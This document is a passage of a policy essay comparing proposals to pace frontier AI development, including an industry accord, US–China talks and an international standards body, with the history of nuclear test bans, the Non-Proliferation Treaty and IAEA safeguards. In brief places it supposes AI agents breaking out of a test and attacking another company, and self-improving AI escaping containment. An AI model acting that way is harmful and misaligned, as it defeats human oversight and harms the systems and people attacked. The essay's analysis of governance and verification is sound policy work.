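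Amodei's proposal for evaluators comes closest to setting a condition for lifting restrictions, but that condition would be far easier to meet than scientific consensus. A small team can confirm that one company has taken adequate care with one model without establishing that experts elsewhere agree or that the public wants the model. Amodei says society must help decide how people use AI, and he hopes slower progress would leave time for public debate, but he does not make public approval a condition.

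By November he had also become more explicit about what he would not support. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is hard to reconcile with his company's paper from five months earlier, which favored having the option of a temporary pause and predicted that Anthropic would use it if others did. He now proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control the pace of frontier AI development more generally.

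### What governments have accepted

Governments have accepted much less. Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The G20's principles of September 2026 oppose creating new regulators specifically for AI. Some American legislators are more receptive. Gottheimer, a member of Congress, endorsed the employees' statement and called for mandatory rules in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026).

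On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI). The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the text. Each company promises to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to prevent them from hacking other systems. An internal team and then an outside auditor check that these controls work, and a board committee receives the reports. None of these commitments limits how fast a company may improve its models.

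The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding, Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reported. The text says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. The heads of some other large technology companies, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The White House has since set deadlines of 31 December for the six companies to have their promised internal teams and outside auditors, and 31 January 2027 for the minimum standards, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).

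The US government has shown that it can restrict AI companies. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*. Anthropic suspended both models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials also forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These orders limited who could use finished models but did not stop either company from training its next one.

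Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Washington in late September. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) has three sentences on AI, which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes. According to the White House statement, the two countries established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", scheduled the next exchange for November at the latest, and agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. China's one-page account also mentioned the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

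If American AI agents broke out of a test and attacked a Chinese company, Beijing might think the US government had attacked, and a quick explanation through the channel could prevent retaliation. The staged plan that accompanies the draft US–China treaty puts secure channels between officials in the second stage, after the two countries have begun tracking chips. Neither government has agreed to track chips for the other or to limit training.

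The leaders described their aims differently. Before the summit Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, while Xi called for AI to remain "always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Afterwards Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it led China by at least a year. Comparisons of released models suggest a shorter lead of three to nine months. If Trump is right, the United States could safely slow down more than most people in the debate assume, but he treats the lead as a reason not to slow down.

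They met again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, and China's account repeated the phrase about human control. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November that neither side's written statements after the talks contained that agreement. Because only the US has described it, and only in speech, it would be hard to enforce. As of early December, no published US–China text obliges either country to slow, limit or open up its AI development.

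### Objections to the developers' proposals

Critics suspect the companies of acting out of self-interest. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion days before its June paper. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow. Anthropic would keep its lead if every company slowed equally.

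That explains less well why Anthropic's rivals agree, since Altman and Musk would both have reason to resist a slowdown that preserved Anthropic's lead. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that agreement among such bitter rivals was a warning worth heeding. METR has also independently confirmed that progress at Anthropic has accelerated, so the company's warning could be true even if it benefits from giving it.

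Regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, is a more serious problem. If the leading companies set common limits on progress, they could choose limits that hurt newcomers more than themselves. Besides agreements among companies, Amodei wants legislation and outside evaluators, which would help. He compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. But unlike bank supervisors, who have legal powers, evaluators invited by a company can do little except report what they find, and the company may restrict even that, as Anthropic did when it redacted parts of METR's report.

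Developers who think AI is moving too fast could also slow down on their own. Anthropic accepts that a single lab could pause immediately but argues that this would mostly change who is in front. That is probably true of a long halt but less convincing for a short one. OpenAI paused its own model training after the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios, and it is still one of the two leading companies. In thezvi's view, labs could also move staff and computing power from capabilities to safety and gain commercially from it, because customers want systems they can trust. Companies could do all of this without a treaty, so the lack of one does not excuse inaction.

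Others consider the proposals naive about China. The technology analyst Rob Enderle told SiliconANGLE (2026) that tracking computing resources and research around the world is far harder than monitoring nuclear facilities, so rivals might ignore a pause and take the lead. Anthropic concedes that developers could hide training runs far more easily than missile silos, and that arms control inspection systems took decades to build. But neither Anthropic nor Amodei proposes that the United States pause alone and hope that China follows.

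A frontier training run would also be fairly hard to hide. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which today's largest have probably passed, would take 10,000 H100s about 234 days at half their maximum speed, and satellites can probably spot a data centre that large. A site with 1,000 chips would be easier to hide but would need more than six years. A slowdown that applied only to the largest runs should therefore be easier to verify than the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, at least until algorithms improve. Checking how far a company has automated its research would be harder, because inspectors would need to monitor what its models do.

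China also has reasons to be suspicious. The state-run Global Times described Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly, according to Alberto. Amodei's terms give this criticism some support. He promises that pacing would not sacrifice the American lead, and he wants to keep export controls on chips while seeking China's cooperation. An agreement on those terms would lower China's risk of catastrophe but make it harder for China to catch up. Roussel and colleagues' model suggests that a laggard that hopes to overtake the leader may refuse such terms. To get inspections, the United States might have to relax some of its chip controls, which Amodei has not proposed.

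Some critics reject the premise that AI is becoming dangerous. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) compares the June paper to the 2023 pause letter and notes that humanity has survived and American unemployment was only 4.3%. The unemployment figure is a fair reply to predictions that AI would have eliminated most jobs by now, but it is weak evidence about whether people can control AI. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack six weeks after the article appeared.

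Nate Soares of MIRI thinks the employees' statement does not go far enough. He says experts disagree over whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or one above 90%, and that engineers would immediately close a bridge with such odds. He also doubts that security measures or oversight could contain an AI that was improving itself. In reply, thezvi accepts that the wording understates the danger but argues that a blunter text would have attracted fewer and less senior signatories. He is probably right, but the vague wording means that a government could not assume the signatories would support a pause. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of those he had spoken to did not want one.

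### Proposals for an international body

Karpf's question of who should set the pace would remain even if companies and governments agreed to slow down. In October, about 400 scientists signed a letter asking for an international body to oversee AI. In December, Robert Trager of Oxford University proposed in *Foreign Affairs* a standards body modelled on financial regulation.

Financial regulators have long agreed on international rules without a treaty. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, sets minimum standards for how much capital banks should hold. These standards have no legal force in a country until it adopts them. The Financial Action Task Force, which works against money laundering, reviews countries and publishes lists of those that fall short. Banks elsewhere become warier of dealing with the listed countries, which gives countries a commercial reason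 to comply. China and the United States belong to both bodies.

An AI body that followed this pattern could set standards for testing models and reporting large training runs, and national regulators would enforce them. That might be compatible with the G20 principles if countries used their existing regulators. Countries that met the standards could get easier access to chips or cloud computing. The body could also decide when a slowdown should begin and end, which Anthropic's paper leaves open.

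Speed is the main difficulty. The Basel Committee completed its response to the 2008 financial crisis only in 2017, while Amodei worries about what AI agents could do within a year. A bank that breaks the rules can also fail without ending the financial system, and governments can repair much of the damage. If a developer lost control of a superintelligence, a poor rating for the developer's home country would come too late. A standards body would therefore be better suited to the current stage, when models are dangerous but can still be contained, than to a prohibition on superintelligence.

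## Nuclear test bans

Countries test nuclear weapons mainly to find out whether new designs work, so a ban on testing would slow the arms race without taking away any weapons. In the summer of 1958, before diplomats negotiated a ban, the nuclear powers asked scientists whether a country could test in secret without being detected. The scientists agreed in under eight weeks that a worldwide monitoring network could police a ban, but new data soon led them to disagree. Governments did not conclude a complete ban until 1996. It has never entered into force, because nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so.

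### The Conference of Experts

Since 1946, the United States had wanted a working control system before any arms agreement, while the Soviet Union wanted to ban nuclear weapons first. According to Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, President Eisenhower refused to open political talks on a test ban until scientists had agreed how to monitor one. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev objected that technical experts could not solve political problems, but he accepted this condition in May 1958.

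Experts from four Western and four Eastern countries met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. The US government described their task as purely technical, but it balanced a supporter of a test ban with an opponent in its delegation. The table gives the experts' main conclusions as described in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, a declassified CIA article by Scoville. A kiloton is the explosive force of 1,000 tonnes of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15 kilotons.

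| Place of explosion | Main signs | What the experts agreed |
|---|---|---|
| In the air | Sound waves, radioactive debris, radio signals | Good chance of detecting 1 kiloton |
| Under the ocean | Sound waves in water | Instruments can detect even small explosions 10,000 km away |
| Underground | Seismic waves | Instruments can identify at least 90% of disturbances at 5 kilotons, but few at 1 kiloton |
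| Very high altitude | Radiation, light, changes in the upper atmosphere | Promising methods, but no recommendation |

Underground tests were the hardest to identify, because a small explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does. The Western delegation first calculated that identifying 1-kiloton explosions would take about 650 stations, while the Soviets proposed 100. They narrowed the gap by designing the network for 5-kiloton explosions instead. The West then wanted 160 to 170 stations on land and the Soviets 130, and the Soviets eventually accepted the Western figure. With about 30 specialists at each station, the network would have needed about 5,000 specialists.

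Even so, 20 to 100 earthquakes a year would have looked like 5-kiloton explosions, according to the experts' report quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* Inspectors would have had to search 40 to 80 square miles each time and might have had to drill hundreds of feet for radioactive material to prove a violation.

The agreement was partly a scientific finding and partly a bargain. The Soviets gave up their optimistic estimates for sound waves after three Western scientists analysed more than 200 observations overnight. They also accepted flights over national territory with foreign observers on board, which Scoville considers a political concession. Eisenhower called the result especially important because the Soviet experts agreed with it, and he offered to negotiate a suspension of tests.

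### New data and muffled explosions

The experts had extrapolated their conclusions about underground tests from a single explosion, the 1.7-kiloton American test Rainier of September 1957. In October 1958 the United States carried out seven more underground tests, five of which produced useful seismic signals. American seismologists concluded that small explosions were considerably harder to identify than the Geneva report had assumed. James Fisk, the head of the American delegation, told officials privately that the new data were more reliable than Rainier's but still very uncertain, and that further tests might shift the estimates either way, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*.

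Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider the data. When experts from both sides finally met over it in November 1959, they derived different formulas from the same five explosions. For a yield of Y kilotons, they predicted a seismic magnitude M of:

- United States: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet Union: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

The formulas agree at about 45 kilotons and diverge for smaller explosions. At 1 kiloton, the American formula gives a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviet one 4.2. Weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones, so this half-magnitude gap greatly affected the inspectors' task. The Americans expected 25,000 earthquakes a year stronger than a 1-kiloton explosion. The Soviets eventually put the number at 3,000, and the 1958 conference had estimated 10,000.

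The Soviets got their figure partly by leaving out the smaller explosions, and they also wanted to exclude stations with unusually low readings. The American mathematician John Tukey accused them of distorting the numbers. Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality, but he found no evidence in the official records that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments.

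The other problem was a theory that a country could muffle a test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity. Because the shock wave has to cross the cavity before it reaches the walls, less of its energy passes into the rock (Michigan Public, 2026). Physicists at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, calculated that this could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. A 300-kiloton explosion, twenty times the size of the Hiroshima bomb's, might then look like a 1-kiloton explosion. Soviet scientists replied that a cavity would make no difference or might even strengthen the signal.

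The American physicist Hans Bethe supported a test ban, but he defended the theory even though it damaged the ban's prospects. This is some evidence that the Americans were not just looking for excuses. A small American test in a salt cavity in 1966 confirmed the effect, though the cavity weakened the signal by a factor of about 70 rather than 300.

A scientific-consensus condition for AI could have the same problem. Early evidence that people can control superintelligence would have to come from a limited number of experiments on weaker systems, and later experiments might overturn it after governments had lifted a restriction. An agreement would therefore need a quick way to restore the restriction. The choice of experts also matters. Members of the UN's AI panel serve in a personal capacity, which should make it easier for them to disagree with their governments than it was for the Geneva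 scientists, who belonged to national delegations.

### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened negotiations on 31 October 1958. The two Western powers stopped testing, and the Soviet Union joined them after two more explosions in early November. The moratorium consisted only of national promises, with no inspectors and no shared rule for ending it. Eisenhower had offered to suspend testing for one year, then renew the suspension annually if a control system was working and the two sides were making progress on disarmament. Nobody built the control system. At the end of 1959 he announced that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first.

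The promises lasted longer than the conditions attached to them, and none of the three countries is known to have tested for almost three years. Meanwhile, the negotiators argued about details. According to Papers Past's *Control Posts Considered*, Britain proposed in September 1960 to install 180 control posts over six years, and the Soviet delegate demanded to know what had happened to the seven his country had planned for Australia.

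France had made no such promise. It exploded its first bomb in February 1960 and kept testing. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* covers its April 1961 test, which took place during the Algerian War. The Soviet Union pointed to the French tests when it resumed testing on 1 September 1961. In about two months it carried out dozens of explosions, including the largest ever, at roughly 50 megatons. The United States resumed underground testing two weeks after the Soviets but did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962.

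People who design AI agreements worry about this kind of breakout. A country cannot organise dozens of nuclear tests in a few days, so the Soviet Union must have prepared while it was still negotiating. The moratorium did not forbid preparations, and nobody could inspect them. An AI pause with the same gap would let a developer assemble chips, data and code for a large training run and start it the day the pause ended.

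### The 1963 treaty

Negotiations continued after the moratorium collapsed, but underground tests remained the obstacle. In March 1962 the United States still held that policing them required an international control system, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation*. The Cuban missile crisis that October gave both sides a reason to accept a more limited agreement.

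The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Each country could detect these tests from afar with its own instruments, so the treaty needed no inspectors or new organisation. Only the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had to ratify it for it to take effect, and it entered into force 66 days after they signed.

France and China did not join the 1963 treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. The nuclear powers that did join moved their tests underground. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but this was ten times the yield at Hiroshima and barely restricted testing. The 1963 treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow the development of weapons.

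The dispute over detection led to better seismology. In the early 1960s the US Defense Department increased government funding for the field more than 30-fold, Barth writes, and the advances later made a complete ban much easier to police. Research on verifying AI agreements could similarly begin well before governments are ready to sign one, as AI company employees called for in a July 2026 statement.

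### The 1996 treaty and its inspections

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions, including those for peaceful purposes. Its monitoring network will have 337 facilities when complete, of which 307 had been certified as of February 2026. The facilities detect seismic waves and sound in water and air, and sample the air for radioactive particles and gases.

The negotiators designed the network to detect explosions of 1,000 tonnes of TNT. Floyd (2026), whose organisation runs the network, reports in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* that it can detect about 500 tonnes, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima yield, and that it detected all six of North Korea's tests. The first of those tests, in 2006, had a yield of less than 1,000 tonnes. Floyd told Chernenko in a Russian newspaper interview, *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение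 к ядерным испытаниям»*, that he expects the network to become still more sensitive but never to detect explosions with yields close to zero.

On-site inspections are supposed to cover the remaining gap. The rules are in the treaty's text, published as the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996):

- Any party may request an inspection, using data from the network or from its own satellites and instruments. A party that makes frivolous requests may have to pay the costs and can lose its right to make more.
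- A council of 51 parties decides within 96 hours, and an inspection needs at least 30 votes in favour.
- Inspectors arrive within six days of the request. They may stay for 60 days, and the council can extend this by up to 70.
- Drilling for radioactive material needs a separate majority vote.

No single country can block an inspection under these rules, whereas the draft US–China AI agreement would let either country refuse one on its own territory. However, 22 council members could stop an inspection by abstaining, and a country with many allies might arrange that.

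The treaty has no expiry date, though a party may leave on six months' notice. Ten years after entry into force, and possibly every decade after that, a review conference can consider whether to lift the ban on underground explosions for peaceful purposes. All the parties at the conference would have to agree, and they would then have to amend the treaty in a way that ruled out any military benefit. A single vote against an amendment defeats it. The conference must take new science into account, but only states vote, and the ban continues if they disagree.

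### The 44 countries that must ratify

None of this applies yet, because the treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named countries have all ratified it, and only 35 have. These are the countries that took part in the final negotiations in 1996 and had nuclear power or research reactors. They therefore include every country then thought able to build a bomb, along with many that did not want to.

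| Country | Status |
|---|---|
| China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, United States | Signed but never ratified |
| Russia | Ratified in 2000, withdrew its ratification in 2023 |
| India, North Korea, Pakistan | Never signed |

The rule was meant to bring in the reluctant countries. Britain, China and Russia did not want to give up testing for good while India, Israel and Pakistan remained free to test. India objected to the rule from the start, and the rule gave it a veto over a treaty it had already rejected.

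The US Senate voted 51 to 48 against ratifying the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty in 1999. Ratification requires a two-thirds majority. Opponents argued that the treaty would make it harder to modernise American weapons and that other countries would cheat undetected, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Russia withdrew its ratification to match the American position, but Floyd told Chernenko that Russia still runs its 32 monitoring facilities and sends their data to Vienna.

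An easier rule for entry into force would have had limited benefits. If the treaty had needed only 60 ratifications from any countries, it would have been in force for years, since 179 have ratified it. But it would still not bind the United States, China or India, and inspectors could not visit their test sites. The main benefit would have been to bind Russia, which ratified in 2000 and would have had to withdraw from the treaty rather than revoke its ratification.

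An AI treaty would need the United States and China in any case, so it makes sense to wait for both to ratify before it takes effect. Requiring every country with large data centres to ratify would repeat the mistake of the 1996 test ban treaty, because any of them could then hold up an AI treaty for reasons unrelated to AI. The broad-support condition in the superintelligence statement governs when a restriction ends, so a holdout would prolong the restriction rather than prevent it.

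### Restraint without legal force

North Korea is the only country known to have exploded a nuclear device this century, and its last test was in September 2017. 188 countries have signed the treaty, and signing already obliges a country not to defeat the treaty's purpose. Most governments have behaved as though it were in force.

Self-interest explains much of countries' restraint on nuclear testing. The United States has carried out more than 1,000 tests, Russia and the Soviet Union 715, and China 45, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *China Has the Most to Gain from New Nuclear Tests*. If the United States resumed testing, other countries would follow and could catch up on nuclear knowledge, according to experts interviewed for *Experts* (Losey, 2025). Eisenhower's science advisers similarly told his administration in 1958 that a halt would preserve American superiority for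 at least several years. China stopped only in 1996, after a final series of tests had helped it perfect a warhead small enough for mobile missiles. A country that is behind in AI may likewise want to reach a particular capability before it agrees to a halt.

Restraint also depends on what other countries do, much as in an assurance game. In November 2026 a Russian envoy said that Russia would take "proportionate" countermeasures if another country tested a nuclear weapon (Comănescu, 2026, *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global. Rusia amenință cu un răspuns proporțional*).

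Countries have become less confident that others will refrain from testing. In October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary quickly denied that any were planned, and the United States had not resumed testing as of late September 2026.

In February 2026 US officials accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test at its Lop Nur site on 22 June 2020. In response, Floyd (2026) said that the network had detected two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart, both far smaller than a 500-tonne explosion would produce, and that nobody could confidently establish their cause from the network's data alone. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) published its ambassador's denial, which cited Floyd. The Star Tribune reported that an American official called the event a probable explosion and complained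 that China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as those near the American site in Nevada.

An inspection might have settled the matter in 2020, but the treaty's inspectors cannot carry out inspections until it enters into force. Until then they can only practise, as about 250 experts from more than 60 countries did in Namibia in autumn 2026. The two governments may also define a test differently. The Hoover Institution notes that Russia and China have not specified what counts as one, but the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) says that all five recognised nuclear powers understand the treaty to ban any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction.

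The cavity problem of 1959 has also returned. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the United States recently set off conventional explosives in a Nevada tunnel to learn how to detect muffled tests, which it suspects China of conducting. The United States has also been pressing for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, and the two countries were discussing them in October, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026). On 19 November Trump, Xi and Putin agreed to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, according to *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says* (Tang, 2026). Reciprocal visits would not need the 44 ratifications, so they may be the quickest way to resolve disputes like the one over Lop Nur.

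### Why a training run is harder to detect

A nuclear explosion releases its energy almost instantly, and the shock travels through rock, water or air to instruments in other countries, so they can detect a test without the testing country's cooperation. A training run uses its energy over weeks or months. Outside observers can see that a data centre draws a lot of power and gives off heat, but it looks much the same whether its chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. An AI agreement would therefore need chip monitoring and access to data centres from the beginning. On-site access is the part of the test-ban treaty that governments have never put into effect.

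Monitors also benefit less from technical progress in AI than in nuclear testing. The physics of explosions does not change, so better instruments have halved the yield that a country testing in secret could hope to hide, from 1,000 tonnes to 500. In AI, better algorithms make inspection harder, because inspectors have to find ever smaller sites to remain as effective.

Missing a violation could also be worse under AI restrictions than under a nuclear test ban. A country might learn something useful from an undetected 100-tonne test, but the test would not overturn the balance between rivals that already have hundreds or thousands of warheads. A single undetected training run that produced a superintelligence could be disastrous.

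The approach of the 1963 partial ban is easier to apply to AI. Governments could start by banning only the largest training runs, which are the easiest to detect, and leave smaller ones until verification improves. The nuclear powers responded to their partial ban by testing underground. AI companies would probably respond by putting more effort into smaller runs and better algorithms, which would become harder to police the longer a second agreement took to negotiate.

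## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the US–Soviet arms treaties

In 1946, the United States proposed that no country be allowed to make the explosive material for nuclear bombs. After that proposal failed, governments settled for the less ambitious Non-Proliferation Treaty, which tries to keep the number of nuclear-armed countries small. The United States and the Soviet Union later agreed to cap their own arsenals.

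### The Baruch Plan

A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and plants built for civilian nuclear power can produce either. In early 1946 an American panel that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer concluded that inspectors could not reliably police such plants while individual countries owned them, because the inspectors would have to guess what each owner intended. The panel proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants. Countries could do safer work, such as medical research, under licence. A country that had its own enrichment plant would then be in violation, whatever the plant was for.

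The financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations that June and added swift punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs, but only once the control system was working.

The Soviet Union wanted the ban to come before the controls, and it had good reasons to distrust the reverse. The United States and its friends held a majority at the UN, so without a veto the Soviet Union could expect to lose any vote on punishment. Foreign managers would have run plants on Soviet territory. The United States would have kept its monopoly during the transition and its knowledge of bomb-making afterwards. Stalin also had his own bomb programme, which produced a successful test in August 1949. Probably no plan acceptable to the United States would have stopped it.

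The draft US–China AI agreement keeps the kind of veto that Baruch wanted to abolish, which makes it easier for the two powers to sign. But its suggested conditions for lifting the restrictions include a single, globally monitored project to develop advanced AI, which is close to the authority Baruch proposed. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, doubts that states would readily create such a project, because it would require perhaps unprecedented coordination and could become powerful compared with any of its members.

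### The bargain between haves and have-nots

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 leaves nuclear plants under national control and divides countries into two groups. The five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons for now. The others promise never to acquire any and to accept inspections. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise in Article VI to pursue negotiations on disarmament.

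The treaty took effect in 1970, after the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 other countries had ratified it. France and China did not join until 1992, but they could not delay it, whereas holdouts have kept the 1996 test ban from taking effect. The Non-Proliferation Treaty now has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

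Inspectors check that states without nuclear weapons keep their commitments under the treaty, but Article VI, which covers disarmament, has no deadline and no inspectors. The world's nuclear arsenals have shrunk from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to 12,241 in January 2025, a figure that Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) takes from a Swedish research institute. But none of the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states has disarmed, and some countries are now enlarging their arsenals.

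### How safeguards work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body in Vienna, carries out the inspections, which it calls safeguards. They combine accounting for material, reviewing the design of plants and visiting sites, as Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) explains. In a typical country the process runs as follows:

1. The government declares its nuclear material and gives the IAEA the design of each plant.
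2. Plant operators record everything that enters and leaves. At regular intervals they measure what they have and calculate the material unaccounted for, which is opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.
3. Inspectors compare the books with their own measurements and samples, and check the seals and cameras they left behind.
4. The IAEA investigates discrepancies and reports whether it can rule out that the country has diverted material.

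The IAEA decides how large a discrepancy matters using a "significant quantity", which is roughly what a country would need for a first bomb after allowing for waste. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 (the isotope that sustains a chain reaction) in highly enriched uranium. Skilled designers need less, and the US government has disclosed that 4 kg of plutonium can be enough.

Accounting works well for fuel rods, which inspectors can count, and less well for liquids and powders. A large plant might extract 8 tonnes of plutonium from used fuel each year. If its measurements are accurate to 1%, its records could be off by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, even if no one has stolen any. The IAEA therefore relies heavily on cameras, seals and resident inspectors at such plants.

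Iraq exposed a bigger weakness in inspections. The IAEA had been checking whether the country's declarations were correct, but had done little to check whether they were complete. Iraq was an NPT party in good standing, and inspectors regularly visited its declared material. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that it had been running a large secret enrichment programme, partly at the site they had been visiting.

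In response, the agency adopted a model Additional Protocol in 1997. Countries that accept it must also report on uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material, and the manufacture of parts such as centrifuges. Inspectors can visit more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and swab surfaces for particles that can reveal enrichment years later. The protocol is voluntary, and about 140 countries have it in force. Iran applied it for two periods and stopped in 2021.

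### Supplier controls

India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. Its members agree on lists of nuclear and dual-use goods, and since 1992 they have generally refused major nuclear exports to countries without IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear activities. The group's guidelines are not legally binding, and in 2008 it exempted India from the safeguards requirement.

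These controls cannot undo leaks of knowledge that have already happened. In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. However, buyers need more than designs to build a bomb. By the time Libya gave up its programme in 2003, it had bought centrifuges, parts and a bomb design, but it was still far from having a bomb.

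### The record since 1970

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today.

| Outcome | Countries |
|---|---|
| Built bombs and dismantled them | South Africa (six bombs) |
| Inherited Soviet warheads and sent them to Russia by 1996 | Belarus, Kazakhstan, Ukraine |
| Ended weapons programmes or work that could have led to them | Argentina, Brazil, Libya, South Korea, Sweden, Taiwan and others |
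| Never joined the NPT and built bombs | India, Israel, Pakistan |
| Joined, announced withdrawal and built bombs | North Korea |

The NPT deserves only part of the credit. American protection made bombs less necessary for South Korea and Taiwan, and South Africa disarmed as the Cold War and apartheid were ending. The treaty did give these countries a way to prove to their neighbours that they had stopped. But two of the countries that disarmed were later attacked. Russia invaded Ukraine after promising to respect its borders, and Western aircraft helped to overthrow Libya's leader eight years after he gave up his weapons programme. These cases might make a country reluctant to give up an AI programme in exchange for promises.

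IAEA inspectors found a discrepancy in North Korea's plutonium declaration, but nobody managed to act on it. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had extracted about 90 grams of plutonium in a single batch, but the IAEA's samples pointed to several batches. When inspectors asked to see two undeclared sites, North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty. It suspended that decision in June 1993, one day before it would have taken effect, and withdrew again in January 2003, claiming that only one day of its notice period remained. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Finke notes that many parties do not recognise the withdrawal, so some still consider North Korea to be in breach of the treaty.

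### Iran and the Security Council

The IAEA cannot punish anyone. If its board finds a country in non-compliance, its statute requires the board to report this to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

On 12 June 2025 the board made such a finding against Iran, which had failed to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. The agency's questions were by then more than six years old. The board deferred its report to the UN Security Council, then deferred it again that September, to give Iran time to change course, according to *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2026), a statement to the board published by the British government. It referred the case only on 9 September 2026, almost 15 months after the finding. The vote was 23 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The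 referral was largely symbolic because Russia and China can veto any sanctions, as Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) points out. Baruch's ban on vetoes was meant to solve this problem.

Military force did not resolve Iran's non-compliance either. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the day after the June 2025 finding, and the United States soon joined in. Iran's parliament then suspended cooperation with the agency. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports Iran's view that the attacks caused the non-compliance, though the finding came before the attacks.

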